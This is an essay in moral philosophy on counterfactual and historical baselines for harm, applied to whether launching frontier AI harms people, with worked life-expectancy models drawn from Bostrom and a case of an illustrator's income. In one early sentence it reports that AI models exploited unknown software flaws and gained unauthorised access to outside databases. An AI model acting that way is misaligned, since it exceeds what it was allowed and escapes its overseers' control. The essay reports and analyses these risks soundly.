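# Counterfactual and historical baselines for judging whether AI development harms people

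## What does it mean to harm someone, and worse off than what?

In moral philosophy, to say that someone has been harmed usually means that they are worse off than in some other state, called the baseline. Philosophers disagree about which baseline to use. Some use a counterfactual baseline, which is how the person would have fared otherwise. Others use a historical baseline, which is how the person fared before. The choice makes no difference for most everyday injuries, but it can matter a great deal for advanced artificial intelligence, which may lengthen people's lives or end them. Depending on the baseline, a company that develops it may count as harming people or as benefiting them, and a government that stops the company may itself count as harming people.

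Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, systems that can write, code and reason across many kinds of task. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining frontier model*, the term refers to the leading edge, so the models it covers change as the field advances. Legislators use the amount of computation that goes into training to set a threshold. California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the European Union's AI Act, which avoids the word "frontier", has a similar threshold at 10²⁵. Developers test these models for signs that they could give real help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or could act on their own beyond human control. Catastrophe risk is the chance that something like this happens on a vast scale, up to the death of everyone. Some of the worry is now supported by recorded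 incidents. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on California's frontier AI law for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe a year of striking advances in mathematics and coding, in which models also exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Those incidents fall far short of a catastrophe, and nobody can work out the probability of one from them.

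### Suffering harm and doing harm

Suppose Ann throws a stone at Bob and breaks his nose. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, separates two questions in this example that philosophers often treat as one. The first is whether Bob is in a harmed state. The second is whether Ann has harmed him, which depends on how her throw relates to that state. If Bob had broken his nose by walking into a door, he would have suffered the same harm, but nobody would have harmed him. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, makes the same distinction in grammatical terms, between harm as a noun and harm as a verb.

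If an AI system kills people, few would deny that they were harmed. But it takes further argument to show that a particular company harmed them when other companies, users and governments also played a part.

A harm can also come with a gain. In another of Unruh's cases, a footballer twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. She earns bonus pay and may well be better off for having scored, but the twisted ankle still harms her in one respect, which philosophers call a "pro tanto" harm. She is harmed overall only if her losses outweigh her gains. In *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston 2025), a parent uses moderate force so that a struggling child gets an advisable vaccination. The parent harms the child in one respect, but probably not overall.

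Not everyone accepts that gains and losses add up in this way. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, discusses a rescuer who can save a person's life only by breaking their arm. Joel Feinberg, the legal philosopher whose analysis of harm Perry takes as his starting point, held that the rescuer did not harm the person, since the life outweighs the arm. Seana Shiffrin, another philosopher of law, argues that the broken arm is still a harm because it brings pain and disability, though saving the life may justify it. Perry sides with Shiffrin. He sees no good reason to think that a person's interests in bodily integrity, dignity, privacy and property all reduce to one underlying interest, and without one, the benefit can't be subtracted from the injury. The disagreement matters to anyone who hopes to gain decades of life from a technology that might also kill them.

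### Four tests

On the counterfactual test, an act harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. In Feinberg's wording, which Perry reproduces, B's interest must be in a worse condition "than it would be in had A not acted as he did". Feinberg's full analysis of harming also required that A be at fault, have no excuse or justification, and violate one of B's rights. Perry drops these requirements because they bear on whether A deserves blame or owes damages, not on whether A harmed B. The counterfactual test is still the leading view. Adam Wingårdh of the London School of Economics argues against counterfactual accounts in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), but calls them dominant.

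Eggleston, following the philosopher Alastair Norcross, sets out three readings of "had A not acted": A stays completely inactive, A is absent from the scene, or A does whatever A would do in the possible world most like ours in which this particular act does not happen. These may be equivalent for a stone-thrower, but for an AI company they are three different baselines: an idle company, no company, and a company that falls back on its next-best plan, such as launching six months later. Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* defends a version close to the first reading, on which an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them.

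The historical test, which philosophers also call the temporal account, is simpler: a person has suffered harm if they are worse off than they were before. Perry requires that some relevant interest "has been caused to worsen or deteriorate in time". He offers this only as a necessary condition, so a setback can meet it and still be too slight, or affect the wrong kind of interest, to count as harm. Perry favours the test largely because a purely counterfactual one cannot distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. Zhou turns it into a test for harming, the causal historical account, on which an event harms a person if and only if it causes them to be worse off than before. Immerman rejects the historical baseline but grants that it has one attraction, which is that nobody has to work out what would have happened otherwise.

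Shiffrin rejects both comparisons in favour of a non-comparative test, on which a person has suffered harm if they are in a bad state, whatever their state was before or would otherwise have been. In her version, which centres on the will, to suffer harm is primarily to have to undergo "conditions from which the person undergoing them is reasonably alienated", such as pain, disability, illness and, in most cases, death. Rabenberg, in *Harm*, calls such a condition a "will-usurping state". Part of Shiffrin's argument uses a simple scale of well-being. If one person moves up from x − 2 to x and another moves down from x + 2 to x, they end up in the same position, yet anyone who compares before with after must say that the first has gained and the second has suffered a harm. Perry does not see this as a problem. If someone eases one patient's severe schizophrenia and someone else aggravates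 another patient's mild schizophrenia until the two are about equally ill, it seems right to say that the first patient benefited and the second suffered harm.

Losses among people who are well off are also a problem for the non-comparative test. Unruh imagines a brilliant professor who takes a drug and loses a few points of IQ. She is still very intelligent, so she is not in a bad state, but she seems to have been harmed. Shiffrin appears willing to deny this, since she criticizes comparative accounts for counting a billionaire's accidental loss of a thousand dollars as a harm. Unruh proposes a hybrid account, on which people suffer harm if their lives contain things that are bad for them or if their well-being is lower than it was before. This covers both the professor and someone born with a painful condition, who has never been better off.

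A moralised test brings in duty. An act harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been had the agent acted as they ought to. Feinberg arrived at this almost in passing. He imagined a doctor who treats a patient and improves his condition, but who through negligence improves it less than she should have. The patient is better off than before, and better off than with no treatment, and Feinberg still wanted to say that the doctor had harmed him. To get that result he had to change the baseline, in a footnote, from what would have happened without the act to what would have happened had the doctor done her duty. (Perry's view is that she failed to confer a benefit, duty or no duty.)

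Immerman examines a moralised baseline called the "moral minimum", where the agent meets every obligation and does nothing beyond that. He objects with a case in which a parent throws a rock at a dog that is about to attack a toddler, injuring the dog's shoulder. The parent was obliged to throw the rock, so the dog is no worse off than it would have been under the moral minimum. This baseline therefore implies that the parent did not harm the dog, despite the injury. It also implies that no one who does their duty ever harms anybody, which is hard to accept.

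Bob's case raises none of these problems. His nose was sound before Ann threw the stone, and it would have stayed sound if she had not thrown it, provided nobody else was ready to throw another. A broken nose is painful and a bad thing to have, and Ann ought not to have thrown the stone. Bob is harmed by all four tests, which is probably why people can use the word "harm" all their lives without settling on one of them.

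### Why the word carries weight

Harm has a special place in moral argument. Eggleston points to the Hippocratic "First, do no harm" and to John Stuart Mill's principle that coercing people is justified only to prevent harm to others. He thinks people of any ethical outlook will want to be able to judge that an act harms a person. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, adds that preventing and relieving harm seem, at least presumptively, to matter more than providing comparable benefits, and often more than greater ones.

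In practice, this affects who owes reasons. Fiona Woollard, a philosopher who works on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, gives an example in the 3:16 AM interview *On doing and allowing harm*. She has a moral reason to run a marathon for a life-saving charity, and there may be no strong reason against it, but nobody thinks they can demand that she justify not running. If she had broken a stranger's nose, the stranger could demand a justification. The burden of justification is this duty to give sufficient reasons before acting, and it falls on whoever would otherwise wrong someone.

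Some philosophers think there is no moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a pair of cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones means to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones behaved no better than Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

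Warren Quinn replies that Rachels's pair of cases tests the wrong thing. The right against being killed is harder to override than the right to be saved, so killing needs a stronger justification, but two acts that both lack any justification can still be equally bad. He compares the right to keep people out of one's home. The police can override it more easily than an ordinary citizen can, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Rachels's pair therefore doesn't seem to refute the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Quinn's reply will not persuade a consequentialist, who holds that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and that a company that launches an AI system and a government that forbids the launch are responsible in the same way for the results.

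For everyone else the baseline matters a good deal, because it determines which of the two has to give reasons. This also creates a difficulty for the counterfactual test. If leaving people without a benefit can count as harming them, then either Woollard does owe somebody an explanation about the marathon, or harm matters less than people suppose. Neil Feit and some other defenders of the test give harm a more limited role in moral theory, but *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that Feit's defence of this move fails.

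### Ana's case

Suppose a developer is about to launch a new and far more powerful AI system. If nobody launches one, a person named Ana can expect to live another 40 years. The launch has a 5% chance of killing everyone at once and a 95% chance of going well and giving Ana 60 more years.

The structure of the case and most of its numbers come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He estimates average remaining life expectancy at 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of roughly 73. The 60-year figure comes from his cautious scenario, in which medicine improves but the underlying processes of ageing perhaps stay the same. In his main scenario, AI brings rejuvenation and the figure is about 1,400 years. He leaves the risk of immediate universal death as a variable, and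 the 5% in the case is a convenient value for it. Bostrom concedes that in reality there may be no single moment of launch, only a gradual series of advances and deployments, but a single moment makes the structure easier to see.

Bob's nose had already broken when we applied the tests to his case. Before the launch, Ana has only a prospect, which is a range of outcomes, each with its own probability. Applying a test to each outcome separately (Ana dead, Ana with 60 years) may give a different result from applying it to the prospect as a whole. The result may also depend on whether we net gains against losses, as Feinberg did, or follow Perry and consider a danger to Ana's life separately from the extra years she will probably get.

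The counterfactual test compares Ana's prospects with and without the launch. If it goes ahead, she has a 5% chance of dying immediately and a 95% chance of living 60 more years. Otherwise, she has 40 more years.

The historical test uses Ana's condition on the day before the launch as its baseline, instead of the world without the launch. This requires deciding what counts as her "condition". It could be her health and safety on that day. It could also include the 40 years she had to look forward to, but those are a forecast, and the historical test was supposed to avoid forecasts of what would have happened.

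The non-comparative test depends only on whether the state in which the launch leaves her, either dead or alive with decades ahead of her, is a bad one. How long she would have lived without the launch and what state she was in the day before it are both irrelevant.

The moralised test compares how Ana fares with how she would have fared had the developer acted as it ought to. Perhaps it ought to cancel the launch, in which case the baseline is 40 years, or wait until the risk is lower. If it ought to launch exactly as planned, the launch cannot harm her on this test, even if it kills her. Setting the baseline therefore requires first deciding what the developer owes her.

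## Would people be better off if advanced AI were not built?

To apply the counterfactual test to Ana, we need to describe the world without the launch. In the simplest version, nobody ever builds superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task), and life goes on much as it does now. In a February 2026 paper, Bostrom starts from this world and concludes that people now alive could expect longer lives with a launch than without one, even if the launch were quite likely to kill them all.

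Bostrom reaches this conclusion from a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter only in how they affect particular people, in this case those now alive. In reply to critics, he said he would not defend this view as correct, but that it might be part of a more plausible one. The person-affecting view suits the question of harm fairly well, because on all four tests harm is always harm to somebody.

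### Surgery or Russian roulette

Several critics of the race to build superintelligence, including the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, have compared it to Russian roulette. A roulette player can stay safe by putting the gun down, and is no healthier after pulling the trigger and surviving. Bostrom rejects the comparison because people now alive have no such safe option. He compares them instead to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a small but slowly rising daily risk of a fatal cardiac event. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health.

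*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues against building superintelligence. Nick Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, and never building superintelligence would not reduce that toll. It would also leave people exposed to other catastrophes, a danger Bostrom expects to grow as other powerful technologies emerge.

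He is right that the counterfactual baseline is not safe, since Ana's 40 years are an average over everything that might kill her. But the patient in his analogy has only months to live, unlike most people. Ana is more like a healthy woman of 33 whose surgeon offers her an operation against ageing that has a one-in-twenty chance of killing her. She might well accept, but she would want to know how many years she could gain and whether the surgeon was likely to get better at the operation.

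### Now or never

Bostrom's simplest model offers a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine lowers everyone's death rate to that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.05 to 0.08% a year, and keeps it there. At a constant 0.07% a year, people live for 1/0.0007 years on average, which is roughly 1,400. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Writing x for the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

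(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If success would bring only 60 years, the condition becomes (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the cut-off falls to about 33%.

The general version allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Launching is better for people now alive if

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀)

Here m₀ is the annual mortality hazard before the launch, roughly a person's chance of dying in a given year, and m₁ is the hazard after a successful launch. When the hazard is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by the hazard, so 40 years corresponds to m₀ = 0.025 and 1,400 years to m₁ ≈ 0.0007. The weights q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. Life without a launch is therefore worth q₀/m₀, and life after a successful one is worth q₁/m₁. Launching is better if (1 − x) · q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀, which rearranges to the formula.

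Bostrom works out the highest acceptable risk for several combinations:

| Life expectancy after success | Life equally good | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The quality weights hardly matter when 1,400 years are at stake, but they largely determine the result when only 60 are. Nobody has a good way to estimate how much better life after superintelligence would be.

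The 97% figure is easy to misread because it is based on average lifespans. At a 97% risk, Ana's life expectancy with a launch is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, two more than without one. But she would almost certainly die that day, and the average stays above 40 only because she has a 3% chance of a very long life. Bostrom grants that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. In his later models, the value of a life therefore rises less than in proportion to its length. His main version, based on studies of how people value extra years, raises length to the power 0.74. Making only this change to the now-or-never choice lowers the cut-off from 97% to 93% for a 1,400-year life, and from 33% to 26% for a 60-year life.

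### Waiting for a safer launch

A developer can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. The cost is that some people will die during the wait who would have benefited from an earlier launch. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction each year. If r is the matching continuous rate of decline, the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt), and a person's expected remaining years are

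E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The part before the plus sign is how long a person can expect to live during the wait. The part after it is the probability of surviving until the launch, times the probability that the launch succeeds, times life expectancy after a successful launch.

E(t) is highest if the developer waits until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r) and then launches. With 1,400 years at stake and a risk that falls by 10% a year, that threshold is about 19%. A developer facing a 20% risk would maximise life expectancy by waiting about eight months, and one facing a 5% risk by launching at once. If the risk fell by 50% a year, the threshold would be only 3.4%, because each month of waiting would reduce the risk much more. Waits are longest when progress is fairly slow, because very fast progress soon brings the risk down to the threshold, and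 with hardly any progress waiting achieves little.

The calculations so far value a year of life many centuries from now as much as next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3% a year, to represent people who care less about the further future. Discounting reduces the value of a very long life far more than that of an ordinary one. At 3%, Ana's 40 years are worth about 18 discounted years, and 1,400 years are worth only about 33. By the same arithmetic, the cut-off for the now-or-never choice falls from 97% to about 44%, or from 33% to about 15% for a 60-year life.

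Discounting also lengthens many of the best waiting times in Bostrom's tables, which assume a 1,400-year life after success:

| Initial risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29 years |
| 50% | 0% | none | never launch |

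(The undiscounted table has at least one wrong entry. For an initial risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, it gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.) If life after the launch were also much better than life now, discounting could have the opposite effect, because impatient people lose more by waiting for the good years.

A more elaborate version separates the years before a system is ready from any pause between that point and its release. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use it to help them. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also models a developer who does not know how risky the system is and tests its safety repeatedly. That developer does best without a fixed launch date,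 launching early if the tests keep going well and waiting if they don't.

Bostrom does not estimate how fast safety research lowers the risk. His tables cover rates from no progress to a 99% reduction in risk every year, and the best policy in them ranges from launching immediately to never launching.

### What "not built" can mean

In Ana's case, launching now gives her 0.95 × 60 = 57 expected years. If nobody ever launches, she has 40, so launching adds 17. Now suppose that, if the developer did not launch today, it would spend five years on safety work and cut the risk from 5% to 1%. Ana's ordinary risk of death stays at 1/40 a year, so she has about an 88% chance of living to see the launch. Her expected life is then 4.7 years during the wait plus 0.8825 × 0.99 × 60 = 52.4 years after it, or about 57.1 years in total. Compared with this alternative, launching now shortens her expected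 life by about six weeks.

If the risk fell at the same steady rate throughout (a little over a quarter each year), other delays would compare with an immediate launch as follows:

| What would happen otherwise | Risk at launch | Ana's expected years | Effect of launching now instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever launches | none | 40 | gain of 17 years |
| Launch after 2.3 years (the best wait) | 2.4% | 57.5 | loss of 6 months |
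| Launch after 5 years | 1% | 57.1 | loss of 6 weeks |
| Launch after 10 years | 0.2% | 55.5 | gain of 18 months |

One person can therefore call the launch a great benefit to Ana and another can call it a slight harm, and they may agree about every number. They disagree only about what would have happened otherwise. Eggleston's three readings of "had A not acted" bear directly on this. If we imagine a company that stays idle for good and has no competitors, Ana has 40 years. If we ask what the company would really have done, the answer is probably that it would have launched later, since a company that has built such a system is unlikely to abandon it over a missed date. (A rival might also launch in the meantime.)

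The six-week loss is too small to support a firm conclusion. If five years of safety work reduced the risk only to 2%, waiting would give Ana 56.6 years, and launching now would again be better for her. The 17-year gain is much less sensitive to the exact risk, but it depends on nobody launching for as long as Ana would otherwise have lived.

Even "never" covers several different worlds. Ordinary medicine or narrower AI tools might raise Ana's life expectancy to 60 years without superintelligence, and a launch with a 5% risk would then shorten it by three years. Efforts to prevent a launch might also go badly. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen, such as development moving into secret or military programmes, or governments building an oppressive system of control to enforce a ban. Ana might then have fewer than 40 years, and the launch would look better by comparison.

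The answer also varies from person to person. Suppose a successful launch adds 20 years to everyone's life and carries a 30% risk of killing everyone. Life expectancy would rise from 10 years to 21 for someone with 10 years left, but fall from 60 to 56 for someone with 60 years left. On the counterfactual test, the launch improves the older person's prospects and worsens the younger one's, even if "never" is the right comparison for both. Bostrom draws a similar conclusion from his own models, that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He adds that policies which give extra weight to the worst off would favour launching sooner. Believing that life beyond about 70 adds little would favour waiting longer, but he thinks people who believe this wrongly assume that long lives must bring the illness and loneliness of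 old age today.

### Where the extra years come from

Bostrom's large numbers depend on medical advances that nobody has yet made. When a reader questioned the 1,400 years, Bostrom said the number was "picked somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. He added that his fuller models do not automatically favour an immediate launch if the promised lifespan is long enough. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since with 3% discounting a life of a billion years is worth about 33.3 discounted years, hardly more than the 32.6 for a life of 1,400 years. His reply helps less with the 60-year case, where it is in doubt whether there would be any large gain at all.

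The timing is also optimistic, since death rates in the model fall on the day of the launch. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce mortality quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach people around the world. A superintelligence might shorten that delay, but the model includes no delay.

Other readers objected that superintelligence and ordinary mortality are not the only options. Narrower AI tools could speed up medical research without the same dangers, and cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) might preserve some of those who would otherwise miss the benefits. Bostrom agrees that progress on longevity medicine or cryonics would make a longer wait better for people now alive, but he notes that longevity research has moved slowly and that very few people sign up for cryonics.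 His paper considers a case in which we became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, since most people could still expect to be alive. He gives no probability for such a breakthrough, which is a serious gap because the whole 17-year gain in Ana's case depends on how long she would live without the launch.

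The models also include no result worse than death. One reader suggested that a superintelligence controlled by a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude, which might be worse than dying. If failure meant a life as bad as 60 years of ordinary life is good, the cut-off in the 60-year case would fall from 33% to about 17%. Bostrom observes, however, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of building one than the extinction figures imply.

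### Life expectancy and what people want

A person's interests may include more than years of healthy life. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that people also want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. He complained that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's preferences, as though a planner decided when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that analysing the trade-offs can still inform it. He accepted that people who care about their children have reason to prefer a later launch, but said that people who care about their ageing parents have reason to prefer an earlier one.

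The mathematician Olle Haggstrom is more critical of the exercise in *Full speed ahead!*. He writes that most ordinary people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess rather than a survey result, but it is plausible, and a model that puts the acceptable risk at 97% needs some explanation of the difference. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, which Haggstrom thinks should come from at least a solid majority of the world's population.

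Bostrom can fairly answer that calculating people's life expectancy is a separate task from deciding who may put it at risk. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", since it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions that others may act on. Whether or not that complaint is fair, the point about preferences does affect the counterfactual test. If Ana's life goes well partly because her children and her society have a future, a failed launch deprives her of that as well as 40 years of life.

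The models also give no weight to people not yet born. One reader re-ran Bostrom's timing model assuming that people now alive would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. People now alive could still expect about 1,008 years each, down from 1,120, and by the model's formula the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. No combination of risk and progress in that part of the paper still favoured an immediate launch. So the case for hurrying depends on people now alive being unwilling to make even a modest sacrifice, at least when the promised lifespans are this long.

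### Killing most people to extend the lives of a few

Footnote 21 of the paper prompted perhaps the sharpest objection. In the main text, x is the probability that everyone dies, but Bostrom remarks in the footnote that it could more generally be the expected fraction of the population that dies. A reader applied this to a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% a life of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would again be 42 years, so this launch just barely passes the now-or-never test, as does one with a 97% risk of extinction. Almost everyone would regard the certain killing of 97% of people as an atrocity. The reader added that anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should think the extinction gamble worse, since the survivors of the other launch could have descendants.

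Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy would rise. It ignores how gains and losses are spread among people, and he never meant it to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also gave two reasons to treat the cases differently. First, killing a random 97% of people would leave the survivors and the victims with radically unequal lives, even if everyone had faced the same odds beforehand. Second, killing people may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the measurable consequences are the same.

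The point about inequality is a reason to prefer the gamble, in which everybody shares the same fate, but it doesn't make the gamble attractive. The distinction between killing people and allowing progress is more promising for a government deciding whether to intervene than for a developer deciding whether to launch, because the developer would be the one causing the deaths. The calculation also leaves this distinction out, since a death lowers life expectancy by the same amount whether someone caused it or failed to prevent it. A defender of the launch who relies on the distinction therefore needs more than the counterfactual comparison to support it.

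## Does AI development leave people worse off than they were before?

In life-expectancy figures, a year that someone takes away and a year that someone fails to add count as the same loss. The historical account separates them because it ignores what people might have had instead. Few philosophers accept this account, and even Zhou, who defends it in *What it means to suffer harm*, calls it the "most unpopular account" of harm. But when someone holds AI back, its results differ greatly from those of the counterfactual account, and many people will find them closer to what they already believe.

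### Adding a cause

In Perry's version of the historical test, a person suffers harm only if something caused one of their interests to worsen. The cause need not be a person, since people can suffer harm in a hurricane. Perry rejects a combined test, which would require people to be worse off both than they were before and than they would have been, because the ordinary concept of harm is "relatively minimalist". What would have happened otherwise matters later, when a court decides who must pay and how much. A court could therefore find that a company harmed someone but award little because illness would soon have caused the same loss.

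The standard objection to a before-and-after test is a case that Immerman calls Slow Decline. A doctor treats a patient whose disease makes him feel worse and worse. The patient keeps declining, but more slowly than he would have without the treatment. The treatment helps him, yet he is worse off after it than before, so the test implies that the doctor harmed him. Immerman attributes the mistake to the baseline, which mixes the effects of the disease with those of the treatment. Medical researchers avoid this by comparing treated patients with untreated ones.

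Unruh answers a version of this case by separating suffering harm from being harmed by someone. The declining patient does suffer harm, though less than he would have suffered untreated. It would be absurd to say that the doctor harmed him, but an account of suffering harm doesn't imply that. Zhou offers an account of harming as well, on which the doctor harms the patient only if the treatment causes him to be worse off than before. Because the disease causes the decline, the doctor doesn't harm him on this account. Immerman agrees that adding a causal requirement in this way deals with Slow Decline.

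It also removes some of the historical account's main advantage, which was that nobody had to work out what would have happened otherwise. We usually learn that the disease caused the decline, and the treatment did not, by looking at patients who went without the treatment. Perry accepts that finding a cause may take counterfactual reasoning, and insists only that judging the result to be harmful does not. Zhou relies on common-sense judgements about causes and takes no view on what causation is. Those judgements are good enough when a stone breaks someone's nose, but they help less when an office lays off half its staff a year after buying an AI system, during a recession.

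Adding a causal condition does not solve another of Immerman's cases, Near Accident. A distracted driver is about to hit you, and someone pushes you out of the way. You fall and skin your knee. You were happy and unhurt a moment earlier, so the push made you worse off than before, but it also saved your life. Zhou's account concerns harm in one respect, and it seems fair to say that the push harmed your knee. But a historical baseline has trouble with overall harm. You were alive both before and after the push, so a sum of the changes since then includes only the skinned knee. It leaves out the death that the push prevented, as it would any disaster that an act averts.

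### Late recoveries and bad beginnings

In Delayed Recovery, a patient is about to get well when a doctor gives her a drug that keeps her ill for longer. She is no worse off than she was just before she took it. Unruh replies that the patient is worse off than she was before she fell ill, and that a harm becomes more severe the longer it lasts. Unruh illustrates this with a simple measure, on which a fall in well-being from 100 to 50 that lasts ten years is a harm of 50 × 10 = 500. If the drug delays recovery by another year, it adds 50, so the doctor has made an existing harm worse.

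That explains what the patient suffers, but not why we say the doctor harmed her. Unruh accepts that if the historical test cannot explain this, it is a better account of harm than of harming. This is therefore mainly a problem for Zhou's version, since the drug does not cause the patient to be worse off than she was before taking it.

There are two ways to repair the account. Perry suggests, very tentatively, that the body has a natural potential to heal, and that a drug which blocks this potential makes the patient worse off than before. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whom Unruh cites, proposes more broadly that how well off people are now depends partly on their current chances of good or ill, so the patient was better off when she was about to recover. Both repairs risk turning the historical account into the counterfactual one, because almost any benefit that fails to arrive leaves somebody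 with a blocked potential or a worse prospect. Perry calls the idea "slippery ground" and tries to limit it to potentials that belong to the nature of the person or other being concerned, which would include healing from a fever but not a cure that nobody has invented.

In Bad Start in Life, someone is born with a painful condition and has never been better off. Perry's idea of natural potential might cover a case in which someone does something to a woman's body before she conceives and the child later develops with only one arm, but it doesn't help if the child never had the potential to develop differently. Unruh concedes that the historical test fails here and adds a non-comparative part to her account to cover such cases. Anyone born after an AI launch is in a similar position, because they have no earlier condition to compare with.

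### Growing old after a launch

Suppose the launch in Ana's case succeeds when she is 33, and she lives another 60 years instead of 40. At 80 she will probably be frailer than she was at 33, unless medicine has learned to reverse ageing. She would then be worse off after the launch by a simple before-and-after test, even though she would probably have died at about 73 without it.

This is Slow Decline over a lifetime, and Zhou's account treats it the same way. Ageing, not the developer, made Ana frail. Even the heart patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy fits this description, since he was declining before the surgeon arrived.

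But a historical account that doesn't blame the developer for ageing also gives it little credit for slowing ageing. On a matching account of benefit, the launch benefits Ana only if it causes her to be better off than she was before. Giving her at 60 the body she had at 25 would count as a benefit, but merely keeping her as healthy as she was on launch day would not, however much she valued it. Being alive at 80 is also no improvement on being alive at 33. Most of the 17 expected years that the launch adds in the counterfactual calculation therefore don't count in the historical one, for the same reason that only the skinned knee counts in Near Accident. A person deciding whether to support the launch would surely want to know about those years.

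The fact that people age anyway doesn't excuse a developer whose AI kills them. Decker's *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that everyone now alive will die and that only artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, could plausibly prevent it. It concludes that extinction is "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". The causal historical account doesn't support this argument. If death leaves people worse off than before (which some philosophers dispute), a launch that killed Ana would have made her worse off, and her ageing would no more excuse the developer than it would excuse an ordinary murderer. The counterfactual account doesn't excuse the developer either, since Ana would lose 40 years. The fact that she would have died eventually affects how much she loses, and perhaps how much compensation somebody should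 pay.

### Which "before"?

Ana's case has a single launch day, but companies actually release one model after another. Anyone who says that AI has left people worse off than before therefore has to specify which earlier time they are comparing with.

Consider Marta, an illustrator. Her income rose when she began using early AI tools, then fell as her clients started making pictures with newer ones. The figures are invented and allow for inflation:

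| Compared with | Marta's yearly income then | Her income now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | £30,000 | £32,000 | gain of £2,000 |
| 2023 | £40,000 | £32,000 | loss of £8,000 |
| Last month | £32,400 | £32,000 | loss of £400 |

A defender of the AI industry will prefer 2019 and a critic will prefer 2023. A company about to release another model may think that last month is the only fair comparison. (Some companies use 2023 as a reference year when they assess the risks of their models.)

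Other events also affect the choice of baseline year. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that material living standards reached their highest level in history in 2019, just before what he calls the temporary disruption of Covid. A comparison starting in 2020 would show a recovery that had little to do with AI.

In *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2024) argues that harm in the historical sense is always relative to an earlier time. This is usually the moment just before the person entered the worse state, but the context can call for a different one. In her example, Cesar takes a pill that raises his well-being from 0 to 10 for a while, then the effect fades and he settles at 1. He is now 9 worse off than at the peak but 1 better off than at the start. When he is deciding whether to take the pill, the start is the right comparison,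 because the pill causes the rise but not the later fall, just as a painkiller does not cause the headache that returns when it wears off.

Unruh then changes the case. Cesar's well-being rises from 0 to 10 without any pill and would have stayed there, but he takes a pill that lowers it to 1. His levels are the same as in the earlier case, 0 then 10 then 1, yet this pill clearly harms him.

Marta's income has followed a similar path. If the early tools gave her an advantage that was bound to fade as other people got them, they resemble the first pill, and the right comparison is with 2019. If she would have kept her £40,000 had the newer models not come out, those models resemble the second pill, and the right comparison is with the day before their release. The right date depends on whose conduct we are judging, and for what. A company that made both products could not use Marta's gains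 from the first to show that the second did her no harm.

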